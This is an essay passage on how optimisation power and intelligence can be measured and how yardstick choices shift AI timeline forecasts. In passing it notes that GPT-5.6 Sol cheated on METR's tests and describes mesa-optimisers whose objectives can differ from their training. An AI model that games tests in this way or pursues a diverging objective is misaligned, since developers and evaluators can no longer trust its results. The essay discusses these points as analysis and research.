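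The replies are correct, but they don't help anyone who wants to know how much a system will change, because that requires the value of each outcome as well as its rank. Yudkowsky allows for values in a variant that rates plans by their expected benefit and then measures how few plans are as good. But this still measures rarity, so a rare plan that is barely better than the others also gets a high score.

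### Evolution and the word "process"

In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He had heard a senior AI researcher propose to measure a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint about programmers who count lines of code as output when they should count them as a resource used.

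Evolution is a powerful but inefficient optimisation process. Almost no arrangement of a butterfly's atoms would fly, feed and reproduce, and engineers still can't build a butterfly. But natural selection needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time to produce one, far more than engineers have to work with. Yudkowsky therefore calls evolution stupid by human standards. He later adds breadth to his definition of intelligence, making it *efficient cross-domain optimisation*.

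He writes "optimisation process" rather than "optimiser" partly because natural selection isn't a thing or a person. Neither is the process that produces a nuclear power station, which takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. *Really Powerful Optimization Process*, a short wiki entry by Zack_M_Davis, Grognor and greenrd, gives another reason for the term. "Artificial intelligence" can suggest something humanlike, but a machine with no human traits or feelings could still drastically affect the future.

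Describing an AI system as an optimisation process is useful when someone can predict the result but not the steps. A spectator can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can be fairly sure that it will win. In billiards, by contrast, nobody can predict where the balls will stop without working out every collision. The prediction about Deep Blue depends on its goal and its strength, and would be the same even if its search were nothing like a grandmaster's thinking.

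Yudkowsky also uses the measure to explain why people misjudge machines. If a solution is obvious to people, they assume it would turn up anyway and give no credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. They notice only what would take them some effort. When a machine fails at obvious things, it looks stupid to them, and they conclude that AI has made no progress. They also give little credit for repeated success. Once programmers have written Deep Blue, its hundredth win doesn't impress people any further, although the program had to search for good moves in every game. On this account, how impressive a result seems depends on many facts about human minds, so it is a poor starting point for a measure.

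### Whose ranking of outcomes

A route-planning program comes with a stated goal, but an observer has to infer the goal of an animal, a company or a language model. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that without limits on the possible preferences, any behaviour might count as optimising something. *Defining optimization* describes the extreme case, in which someone sees what a system did and declares that exact outcome its target.

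Yudkowsky argues that a goal should be attributed to something only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails. The chance of that sequence was about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted it would have 30 bits of optimisation power. But stating which sequence the mind wanted also takes 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. If the coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is as short as "it wants to land heads" and predicts as much. "Deep Blue tries to win at chess and is very good at it" does shorten the description, because one short sentence predicts the results of thousands of games.

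Describing an AI system as an optimisation process works well when the system has one stable aim. It is harder with a language model, whose aim changes with its instructions and may not be the one the user wrote down. METR met this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the same behaviour gives a different time horizon depending on whether cheating counts as failure or success. Counting it as failure ranks outcomes by what METR wanted, while counting it as success ranks them by whether the tests passed.

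Some processes have no consistent ranking. In evolution, one version of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky says that such a cycle can't count as optimisation. But one commenter noted that an observer could mistake sensible choices for a cycle, since a prisoner offered food, water or a book every few hours will sensibly choose a different one each time.

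### Which outcomes were possible

The denominator is as much of a problem as the ranking. In the ten-city example it was the number of valid round trips. An analyst could instead count every list of ten names taken from the ten cities, including lists that repeat one city and leave out another. Of the ten billion such lists, 20 describe the shortest round trip, because it can start in any city and go in either direction. The same route now scores 28.9 bits, about 11 more than before, although the program has done nothing more. The increase comes entirely from counting invalid lists as possible results.

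Yudkowsky says the denominator should reflect how likely each outcome would be without optimisation. This is clear for a shuffled pack of cards, but for a delivery driver it could mean a random route or the route the driver would have taken without the program. If sensible drivers choose among a thousand decent routes, the shortest scores at most 10 bits against the second baseline. However, using that baseline makes the measure a comparison with people again, and requires a decision about which drivers to include.

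Even when the set of outcomes is fixed, the number of bits doesn't show how hard the problem was. One of Armstrong's commenters compares subtraction with a notorious problem in logic. Suppose a program has to find the 40-digit binary number that gives a stated total when added to 17. Only one number in 2⁴⁰ works, so finding it takes 40 bits of power. If a formula has 40 true-or-false variables and only one combination makes it true, finding that combination also takes 40 bits. A child could do the subtraction with pencil and paper, but nobody knows a method for the logic problem that stays fast as formulas grow. The commenter complains that, by this measure, a pocket-calculator program is as powerful as a machine that could solve every logic problem of this kind.

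Yudkowsky replied to a similar point, about landscapes with one hill or many, that such differences concern effort. A search that gets stuck in one landscape may be the wrong search, and another kind of mind might find the answer at once. This keeps the definition consistent, but it also means that a developer can't tell from their bits alone which of two systems can solve harder problems.

### Resources and luck

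A program that tries all 181,440 routes and keeps the shortest gets the full 17.5 bits. Commenters on both Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's posts objected that this gives the highest score to a method that requires no intelligence. Armstrong replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its code, hardware, power supply and deadline. If someone destroys an AI system within a year, while it is still searching, it scores zero because it has achieved nothing.

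His reply works only if the search gives no usable result until it finishes. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need almost two years to try them all. But it can keep the best route found so far. If it tries routes in random order, the best one after an hour will typically have about 42 bits out of a possible 56. Brute force therefore scores well even when it runs out of time, although each additional bit doubles the length of the search.

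Yudkowsky suggests dividing by resources to correct for this, but the simple ratio gives silly results. A program that looks at two random routes and keeps the shorter scores about two bits. If that takes a microsecond, it scores two million bits per second, while the hour-long search scores about 0.01. The first program would come out more than a hundred million times as intelligent. Anyone using the ratio also has to decide whether to count time, energy, money or the computing power used in training. Yudkowsky mentions an alternative, measuring how much earlier thinking it would take to get the same result with the same resources or fewer, but nobody has a way to measure that.

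It is also unclear which resources count as part of the system. One commenter observed that he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but would manage only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. His skill is the same in both places. Another asked how optimisation power differs from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. The same problem arises when a language model is given a better harness, since the harness is partly other people's work.

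Luck is easier to deal with, because repeated trials solve most of the problem. Random choice averages about 1.4 bits, and a randomly chosen route has one chance in 181 of being among the best 1,000, so a single score of 7.5 bits proves little. But a program that finds one of the best 1,000 routes for each of twenty different sets of cities is not choosing at random.

A high score can be weak evidence that a process is optimising anything. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* supposes that any optimiser in the situation would reach at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries, but it would count against the presence of an optimiser, because an optimiser would have done much better. The observer has to compare how likely the result is with an optimiser and without one.

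### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference between luck and intelligence with a game. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. To avoid rewarding such luck, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, average over every environment that a computer could describe:

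$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\pi$ stands for the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, to avoid using a discount rate, which would set an arbitrary limit on how far ahead an agent should plan.

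$K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each additional bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

Under these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations score higher. If a puzzle gives the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone continues with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter argue that people prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and that intelligence tests treat this preference as correct.

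Suppose the sum covers only two environments, the first with a complexity of 3 bits, and so a weight of 1/8, and the second with 5 bits and a weight of 1/32. A specialist that gets the full reward in the second and none in the first scores 0.031, while a generalist that gets half the reward in both scores 0.078. Deep Blue is such a specialist, and Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would beat random behaviour in almost every environment, so it should also score higher than Deep Blue.

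This definition works much better than an IQ score for comparing very different machines. IQ only locates someone within a group, as Legg and Hutter note, and the population of machines keeps changing. But nobody can calculate the score it defines, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback and say the score can only be approximated. One of Armstrong's commenters preferred AIQ over counting bits of optimisation power. AIQ is a practical test that Legg later helped to develop.

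The choice of reference computer is a deeper problem than the impossibility of calculating the score. Legg and Hutter say the choice hardly matters, because a program written for one computer will run on another with a translator, and a reasonable computer needs only a short one. That is a good argument for long descriptions, since adding twenty bits to a million makes almost no difference. But the formula for universal intelligence uses the length as an exponent, so twenty extra bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

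Suppose that in the toy example, another computer takes 8 bits to describe the first environment and 2 to describe the second. The weights become 1/256 and 1/4. The specialist now scores 0.25 and the generalist only 0.127, so changing the description lengths by five and three bits has reversed their order. Anyone who wants a definite ranking has to say which computers are reasonable, and that decision determines which environments matter most. The effect may be smaller with real environments, but the heaviest weights always go to the shortest descriptions, where a few bits make the largest relative difference.

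### Products of optimisation and systems that optimise

Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a Toyota Corolla's roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a car. Yudkowsky therefore calls the Corolla optimised, though not optimal, since better cars are possible. The Corolla is the product of its designers' search for such an arrangement and does not carry out a search itself.

A language model is also a product of optimisation, because training adjusts its numerical weights until it scores well. That doesn't show whether the trained model itself searches for good outcomes when it runs. In an influential 2019 paper on learned optimisation, Evan Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimiser*. If the trained system also searches for options that do well by some objective, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective can differ from the base optimiser's. For example,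 natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but the people it produced plan for many other things.

Optimisation power doesn't distinguish between searching for an answer and looking it up. A program that stored the shortest route for every set of cities a company serves would score the same 17.5 bits as a program that searches for the route. The programs would differ if a road closed, because the stored answer would be wrong and the searching program could find another.

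In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. His definition depends on whether the system would still reach the target after interference, whereas Yudkowsky considers how improbable the final result was. Flint also treats the worker and the thing being worked on as one system, so he doesn't need to find a mind inside it.

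His first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to make $(x^2 - 2)^2$ smaller. Starting from 1.0, the guess moves to 1.004 after one step and settles near 1.414 after many. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

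Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. If someone changes the guess to −3, his program settles at −1.414, the other solution. If someone changes it to 100, each step overshoots by more than the last and the guess diverges. These exceptions support his more general point that every basin has an edge.

Builders at a construction site form an optimising system. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, but a barrier will stop it. If a robot has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the combined system can deal with the barrier. Flint says this system optimises more strongly because it can recover from more kinds of disturbance.

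He proposes to describe such systems by their *robustness* (how many kinds of disturbance they survive, and how large), their *retargetability* (whether a tiny change would give them a new target), and whether an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. A robot that moves a vase is easy to retarget, because changing a few values in its memory will make it move the vase elsewhere. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches, but changing its target would mean altering the genes in all of its cells.

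In this scheme, software that recognises faces by passing an image once through a network is an AI system but not an optimizing system. The tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. Whether a system built on a language model is an optimizing system depends as much on the harness around the model as on the model itself. If the model labels an email as spam in a single step, nothing moves towards a target. If a harness lets the same model edit a program, run the tests and try again after each failure, then the model, harness and program together tend towards code that passes.

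*Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition, including Flint's, count the ball in the valley as optimisation, although people are interested in the subject because real optimisation seems unusual or surprising. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case. He also sets no threshold for how large the basin has to be or how small the target, which is a more practical gap. Still, his definition leads directly to an experiment, which is to disturb a system halfway through and see whether it recovers. When Green and colleagues put an extra gate in the racing drone's path, it crashed, so its basin was narrow in that respect despite its quick laps.

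### Services and strange intelligence

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that studies of very advanced AI have usually treated it as a mind inside a rational agent with goals, a model that theorists first developed as an idealisation of human decision makers. On that account, the language of optimisation can bring back the comparison with humans, because it leads people to look for a single agent with a single set of preferences.

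Drexler proposes looking at how developers produce AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what those tasks make possible. In this view, AI consists of many services, such as translation or engineering design. The services can include developing new services, so the whole collection could become as general as any single mind. Agents are only one kind of product within it. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe.

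He also denies that more optimisation power always makes a system more capable or more dangerous, because strong optimisation tightly constrains what a system can be. If developers optimise a translation program heavily for accuracy, speed and low memory use, any part that doesn't help with translation slows the program down or takes up memory, so heavier optimisation should leave less room for such parts. This is a useful correction to the idea that bits add up to a general kind of strength, but it applies less well to a system that developers train on a very broad range of tasks.

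Companies have since built products that only partly fit the services picture. They sell translation, programming and research assistance as separate services, but the same language model often does all of them, and a harness can turn it into an agent. Someone assessing such a product has to look at both the service and the model, because a translation service may do exactly what its customers need while the model behind it can do much more.

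Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI climbs a single line from narrow and subhuman through human-level to superintelligent. They develop a criticism by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who pointed out that a system can be far above people in some areas and far below them in others without ever passing through a humanlike stage. They call human intelligence *familiar* and AI *strange*. The terms openly take people as the reference point for similarity, but not for how much intelligence a system has.

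Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments, but disagree with them about whether it can be reduced to one number. That would require listing the kinds of task, weighting each and combining the scores. They say one such scheme might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result. People also look much less general once the list includes environments that don't suit them, such as the deep sea or interstellar space.

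Legg and Hutter try to avoid this problem by weighting tasks according to their simplicity. Their weights depend on the choice of reference computer, which suggests that the attempt falls short, and on that point Chilson and Schwitzgebel have the better argument. But their conclusion is stronger than it needs to be. If one system does at least as well as another on every task, every set of weights ranks it at least as high, so there is no need to choose between them. The choice affects the ranking only when each system does better than the other on some tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this to remain the usual case between people and AI, because the two work so differently.

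They acknowledge that how much a single number leaves out also depends on how closely abilities are correlated. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have many separate abilities, but Legg and Hutter report that the standard tests for humans all measure approximately the same thing when used properly. Among AI models, the correlation can be measured. Epoch AI's index can predict a model's score on a benchmark the model hasn't taken, which would be impossible if abilities were unrelated. So a single scale may be a tolerable summary of the differences between language models but a bad summary of the difference between a language model and a person.

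Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against generalising from a single test, whether the result is a high score or a ridiculous mistake. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet image-recognition software gives it the wrong label. Later experiments found that the software was responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that it understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence. The comparison is fair as a point about intelligence, but the errors still matter to anyone who relies on the software.

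### Using these ideas to measure something

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) sets out the hope behind much of this work, that optimisation might become measurable in the way information did. "Information" was a vague word until Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication let engineers measure it in bits, whatever the message was. The ten-city example shows how far optimisation is from this, because the same route scored 17.5 or 28.9 bits depending on how the analyst listed the alternatives.

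People have often used the term "optimisation power" without a way to measure it. In *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a LessWrong user reports that they checked every reference to the term in the index of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found no definition. In the replies, Armstrong called it a good informal concept, and better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally. This seems right, because even without a measure the concept helps people think about what a machine might bring about without asking whether the machine resembles them.

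Another reply suggested *regret*, the difference between the best possible result and the one achieved. In the delivery example, a route of 2,020 km has a regret of 20 km, which is much more informative for the driver than a shortfall of ten bits. Regret can also take account of resources, by comparing only methods that finish within a set time. But calculating it requires knowing the best possible result, or at least a limit on it, which is feasible for a route through ten cities but not for a legal memo.

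*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a newer paper by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, defines a related formal measure of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a goal, based on a method for inferring goals from behaviour. It works for a known goal or a whole class of possible goals, which makes it a more exact approach to the problem Hanson raised. The paper provides algorithms and demonstrates them in small-scale experiments. The measure needs a causal model of the system and its surroundings, and writing one for a coding agent working in a company would be far harder than for a small simulated world.

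None of these proposals is ready to replace a benchmark for today's general-purpose models. An analyst can measure optimisation power on problems with a stated goal and a list of alternatives, and can estimate it by sampling on larger problems. If 3 out of a million random routes are at least as short as the program's, the program has about 18 bits of optimisation power. Above about 20 bits, a million samples will probably contain no route as short, and the analyst learns only that the figure is high.

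The same method could compare two language models, using the older model's answers in place of random ones. If a lawyer ranks memos without knowing which model wrote them, and about one in 64 of the older model's memos is as good as a typical memo from the new one, then the new model is 6 bits above the old one on that kind of memo, by that lawyer's ranking. This comparison needs no human baseline, but a human judge would have to read about a thousand memos to measure a difference of 10 bits. The method is more practical for work that a program can score, such as code that has to run within a time limit.

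## How the choice of yardstick changes forecasts

Most forecasters describe future AI by comparing it with people. They estimate when AI will do everything a worker can do, or when a computer will match a brain. Two descriptions that sound alike can lead to dates many decades apart.

### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions concerned feasibility rather than adoption, and excluded work such as jury service,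 where being human is an advantage in itself.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore hardly be later than the date for tasks, yet it has been later in every survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the figures from the latest.

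| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the results in the last row in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

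Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, before the question about all occupations, and named another they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Some people may have thought of physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Others may have predicted when employers will actually replace people.

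Naming a job that is hard to automate may change forecasts a lot. The two milestones reach a 10% chance only ten years apart, in 2027 and 2037, so most of the gap is in the later part of the forecast. That would make sense if the question about occupations led people to think about how long the last few jobs might take to automate. It also fits the gap between AI's results on single tasks and on whole projects.

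Part of the gap may also come from how the forecasts were calculated. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three and averaged the curves. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The year 2116 was 93 years ahead, so for those people the result depended heavily on extending the curve beyond their answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

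The form of the question changed forecasts even for the same milestone. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

### How much comes from the definition

In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 69 years, and changing the form of the question moved it by 17. The previous year's news, including the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, had moved the date by which AI could do every task by 13 years. By this rough comparison, wording affected the average forecast more than a year of unusually fast progress did, though individual answers varied widely.

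Researchers don't seem to base the general date on their forecasts for particular tasks. For 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Many of these tasks were expected in less than ten years, so their dates couldn't have moved 13 years earlier, as the general date did. But anyone who based the general date on task forecasts would still have to explain which remaining tasks had become so much easier.

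Differences in definition don't explain every disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

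This definition sets a higher standard of quality than AI Impacts does, but it leaves out plumbing, surgery and all other mainly physical work. The forecast date is eight years later than 2042, even though leaving out physical work and asking people over a year later might both be expected to make it earlier. The condition makes the difference larger, because someone who gave the median expert's two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. The two groups probably hold different beliefs about progress, and adjusting the definitions would not remove that disagreement.

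Other groups expect looser milestones to be reached much sooner. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and respondents could set the threshold for "a wide range" almost anywhere.

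A milestone can also concern a single occupation, such as AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Someone could agree with Clark and still expect machines not to master every occupation until 2098, if they think skill at AI research will spread slowly to other work.

### The human brain as an anchor

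Some forecasters compare machines with the human brain rather than with human work. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation a brain does and how large a neural network would have to be to match it. She then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a network and when somebody could afford it. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, she put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

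Even a large error in the brain estimate changes the forecast date by only a few years if computing grows fast enough. Suppose a forecaster underestimates the computing needed for training by a factor of 1,000. If the available computing doubles every two years, correcting the error delays the date by 20 years. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, those trends multiply effective computing by 12 to 15 a year. At that rate, the same correction delays the date by less than three years.

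Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects using biological yardsticks to forecast AGI. He begins with an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book projected strong AI for about 2010. His central objection is that evolution and engineers use resources in different ways, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers use 20 watts. He raises the same objection to an older argument that AGI must be very far away because evolution needed about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain.

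A defender can reasonably reply that the brain gives a rough upper limit. Engineers can study brains and copy what works, so they shouldn't need more resources than evolution's blind search did. But an upper limit doesn't support a forecast centred on 2052, because the true requirement should usually be lower and the date earlier. Yudkowsky did expect AI sooner than Cotra, but he presents this as a separate judgement from his objection to the method.

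In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra's report with predicting that larger training runs would drive the current boom. He thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That range leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who still says 2050. It is too soon to score the forecast, since even Cotra's 10% date is five years away.

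So far, Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of the error, and Cotra about the importance of computing. Her method was explicit enough for others to find the mistakes and change the numbers, whereas Yudkowsky has offered few dates. Alexander mentions his even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, but Yudkowsky didn't mean it entirely seriously.

### Is human level a natural stopping point?

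AI Impacts notes that the first machine to match people at every skill would already surpass them at many. A forecast that ends at human level can obscure this by giving the impression that progress pauses there. Yudkowsky argues that the human range is itself narrow. He puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. If so, an improving machine would pass from one to the other very quickly.

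Recent results in knowledge and mathematics seem to support him. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. On GPQA, the best model scored 39% in late 2023, compared with 65% for experts, and models were ahead within about a year. On the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver, after experts had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, another of its systems worked from the problems in ordinary language and scored 35, enough for gold, within the human time limit.

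Games are worse for his argument. The chess program Mac Hack beat amateurs in tournaments in 1967, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 30 years later. Atari agents had passed the usual beginner's baseline in every standard game by 2020, but three years later a leading agent still fell short of most world records. Racing drones have also stayed near the level of human champions since 2022, although the later ones had fewer sensors.

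The list of fast crossings is also biased towards speed because Margondai and colleagues look at the years from 2023 to 2026, a period too short to include a complete ten-year crossing. They also describe a comparison on research-engineering tasks in which the time limit determined whether AI agents outperformed experts. The agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

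The number of years AI takes to cross the human range is a poor measure of how wide that range is, because it also depends on how fast the technology is improving. If computers doubled in speed every two years, chess programmers had about 33,000 times as much computing in 1997 as in 1967. At the recent growth rate of effective computing, the one to two years AI took to go from well below expert to expert on science questions correspond to an increase of between 12 and 225 times. By this rough measure, that range is much narrower than the range from amateur to champion at chess.

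Neither figure directly tests Yudkowsky's claim. He compares minds by their general ability, whereas chess champions differ from amateurs largely because of years of practice. A direct test would require a scale on which mice, people and machines all have a meaningful score, and no such scale exists. The evidence does contradict the practical conclusion that a machine will always pass quickly through the human range, so each skill needs its own estimate.

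There is little evidence that AI progress generally stops at human level. Chess and Go programs kept improving long after they beat the human champions. Progress could still slow near human level for some skills, particularly where developers depend on human examples and have no quick way to check whether an answer is better than the best example.

### What to track instead

Someone who thinks of AI development as an optimisation process would track how much developers can search for better systems, how efficiently they search, and whether better systems speed up the search. Cunningham and colleagues list the main inputs as human researchers, computing for experiments, computing for running AI models that help with research, computing for training, and data. Someone with this view has no special reason to forecast the year in which a machine matches a person.

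Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a system to a given level of capability. The training time needed to match GPT-2, for example, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of the other inputs are harder to track, because AI companies publish almost nothing about how much of their research budget they spend on running models.

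Recent figures suggest that this share is growing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure AI use, which could rise much faster than the researchers' output.

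METR has tried to compare the cost of human and AI results directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% for that money, but stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

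### Whether AI research can feed itself

Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better AI. Yudkowsky and others have long expected this loop to cause very rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues examine when it would produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay the same. In their model, this happens when

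$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, so their ratio is how much progress each increase in effort has produced. $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

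Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the ratio 1. They measure capability with the Epoch index and estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

A year of progress triples efficiency, which adds about seven points to the index. For efficiency to keep tripling each year, research effort also has to triple, and AI would have to supply the whole increase if nobody hired more people or bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point currently adds about 9% to research effort, so seven points would not quite double it, and each round of improvement would be weaker than the last.

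The estimate of a 9% productivity gain per point comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear effect on productivity, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and there is good reason to agree, because the developers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. If the true gain were twofold, the estimate would be about 4% per point.

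An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect is probably growing, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calculation very loose and a first draft.

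The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other numbers unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the present 9% would exceed it. But tenfold growth alone would add about 15 points a year to the index, and larger training runs would add more. Claude models took more than a year to gain 16 points from both sources together, so the threefold estimate fits better.

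Even a loop that passes the threshold might later fall below it, because researchers could run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, however capable the AI that rewrites it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. Such agents could cause a burst of progress that ends when only the difficult improvements are left.

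Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could therefore become much better at optimising code and proving theorems while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to check. Clark's milestone could then arrive early and the automation of every occupation very late.

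### Has this produced better forecasts?

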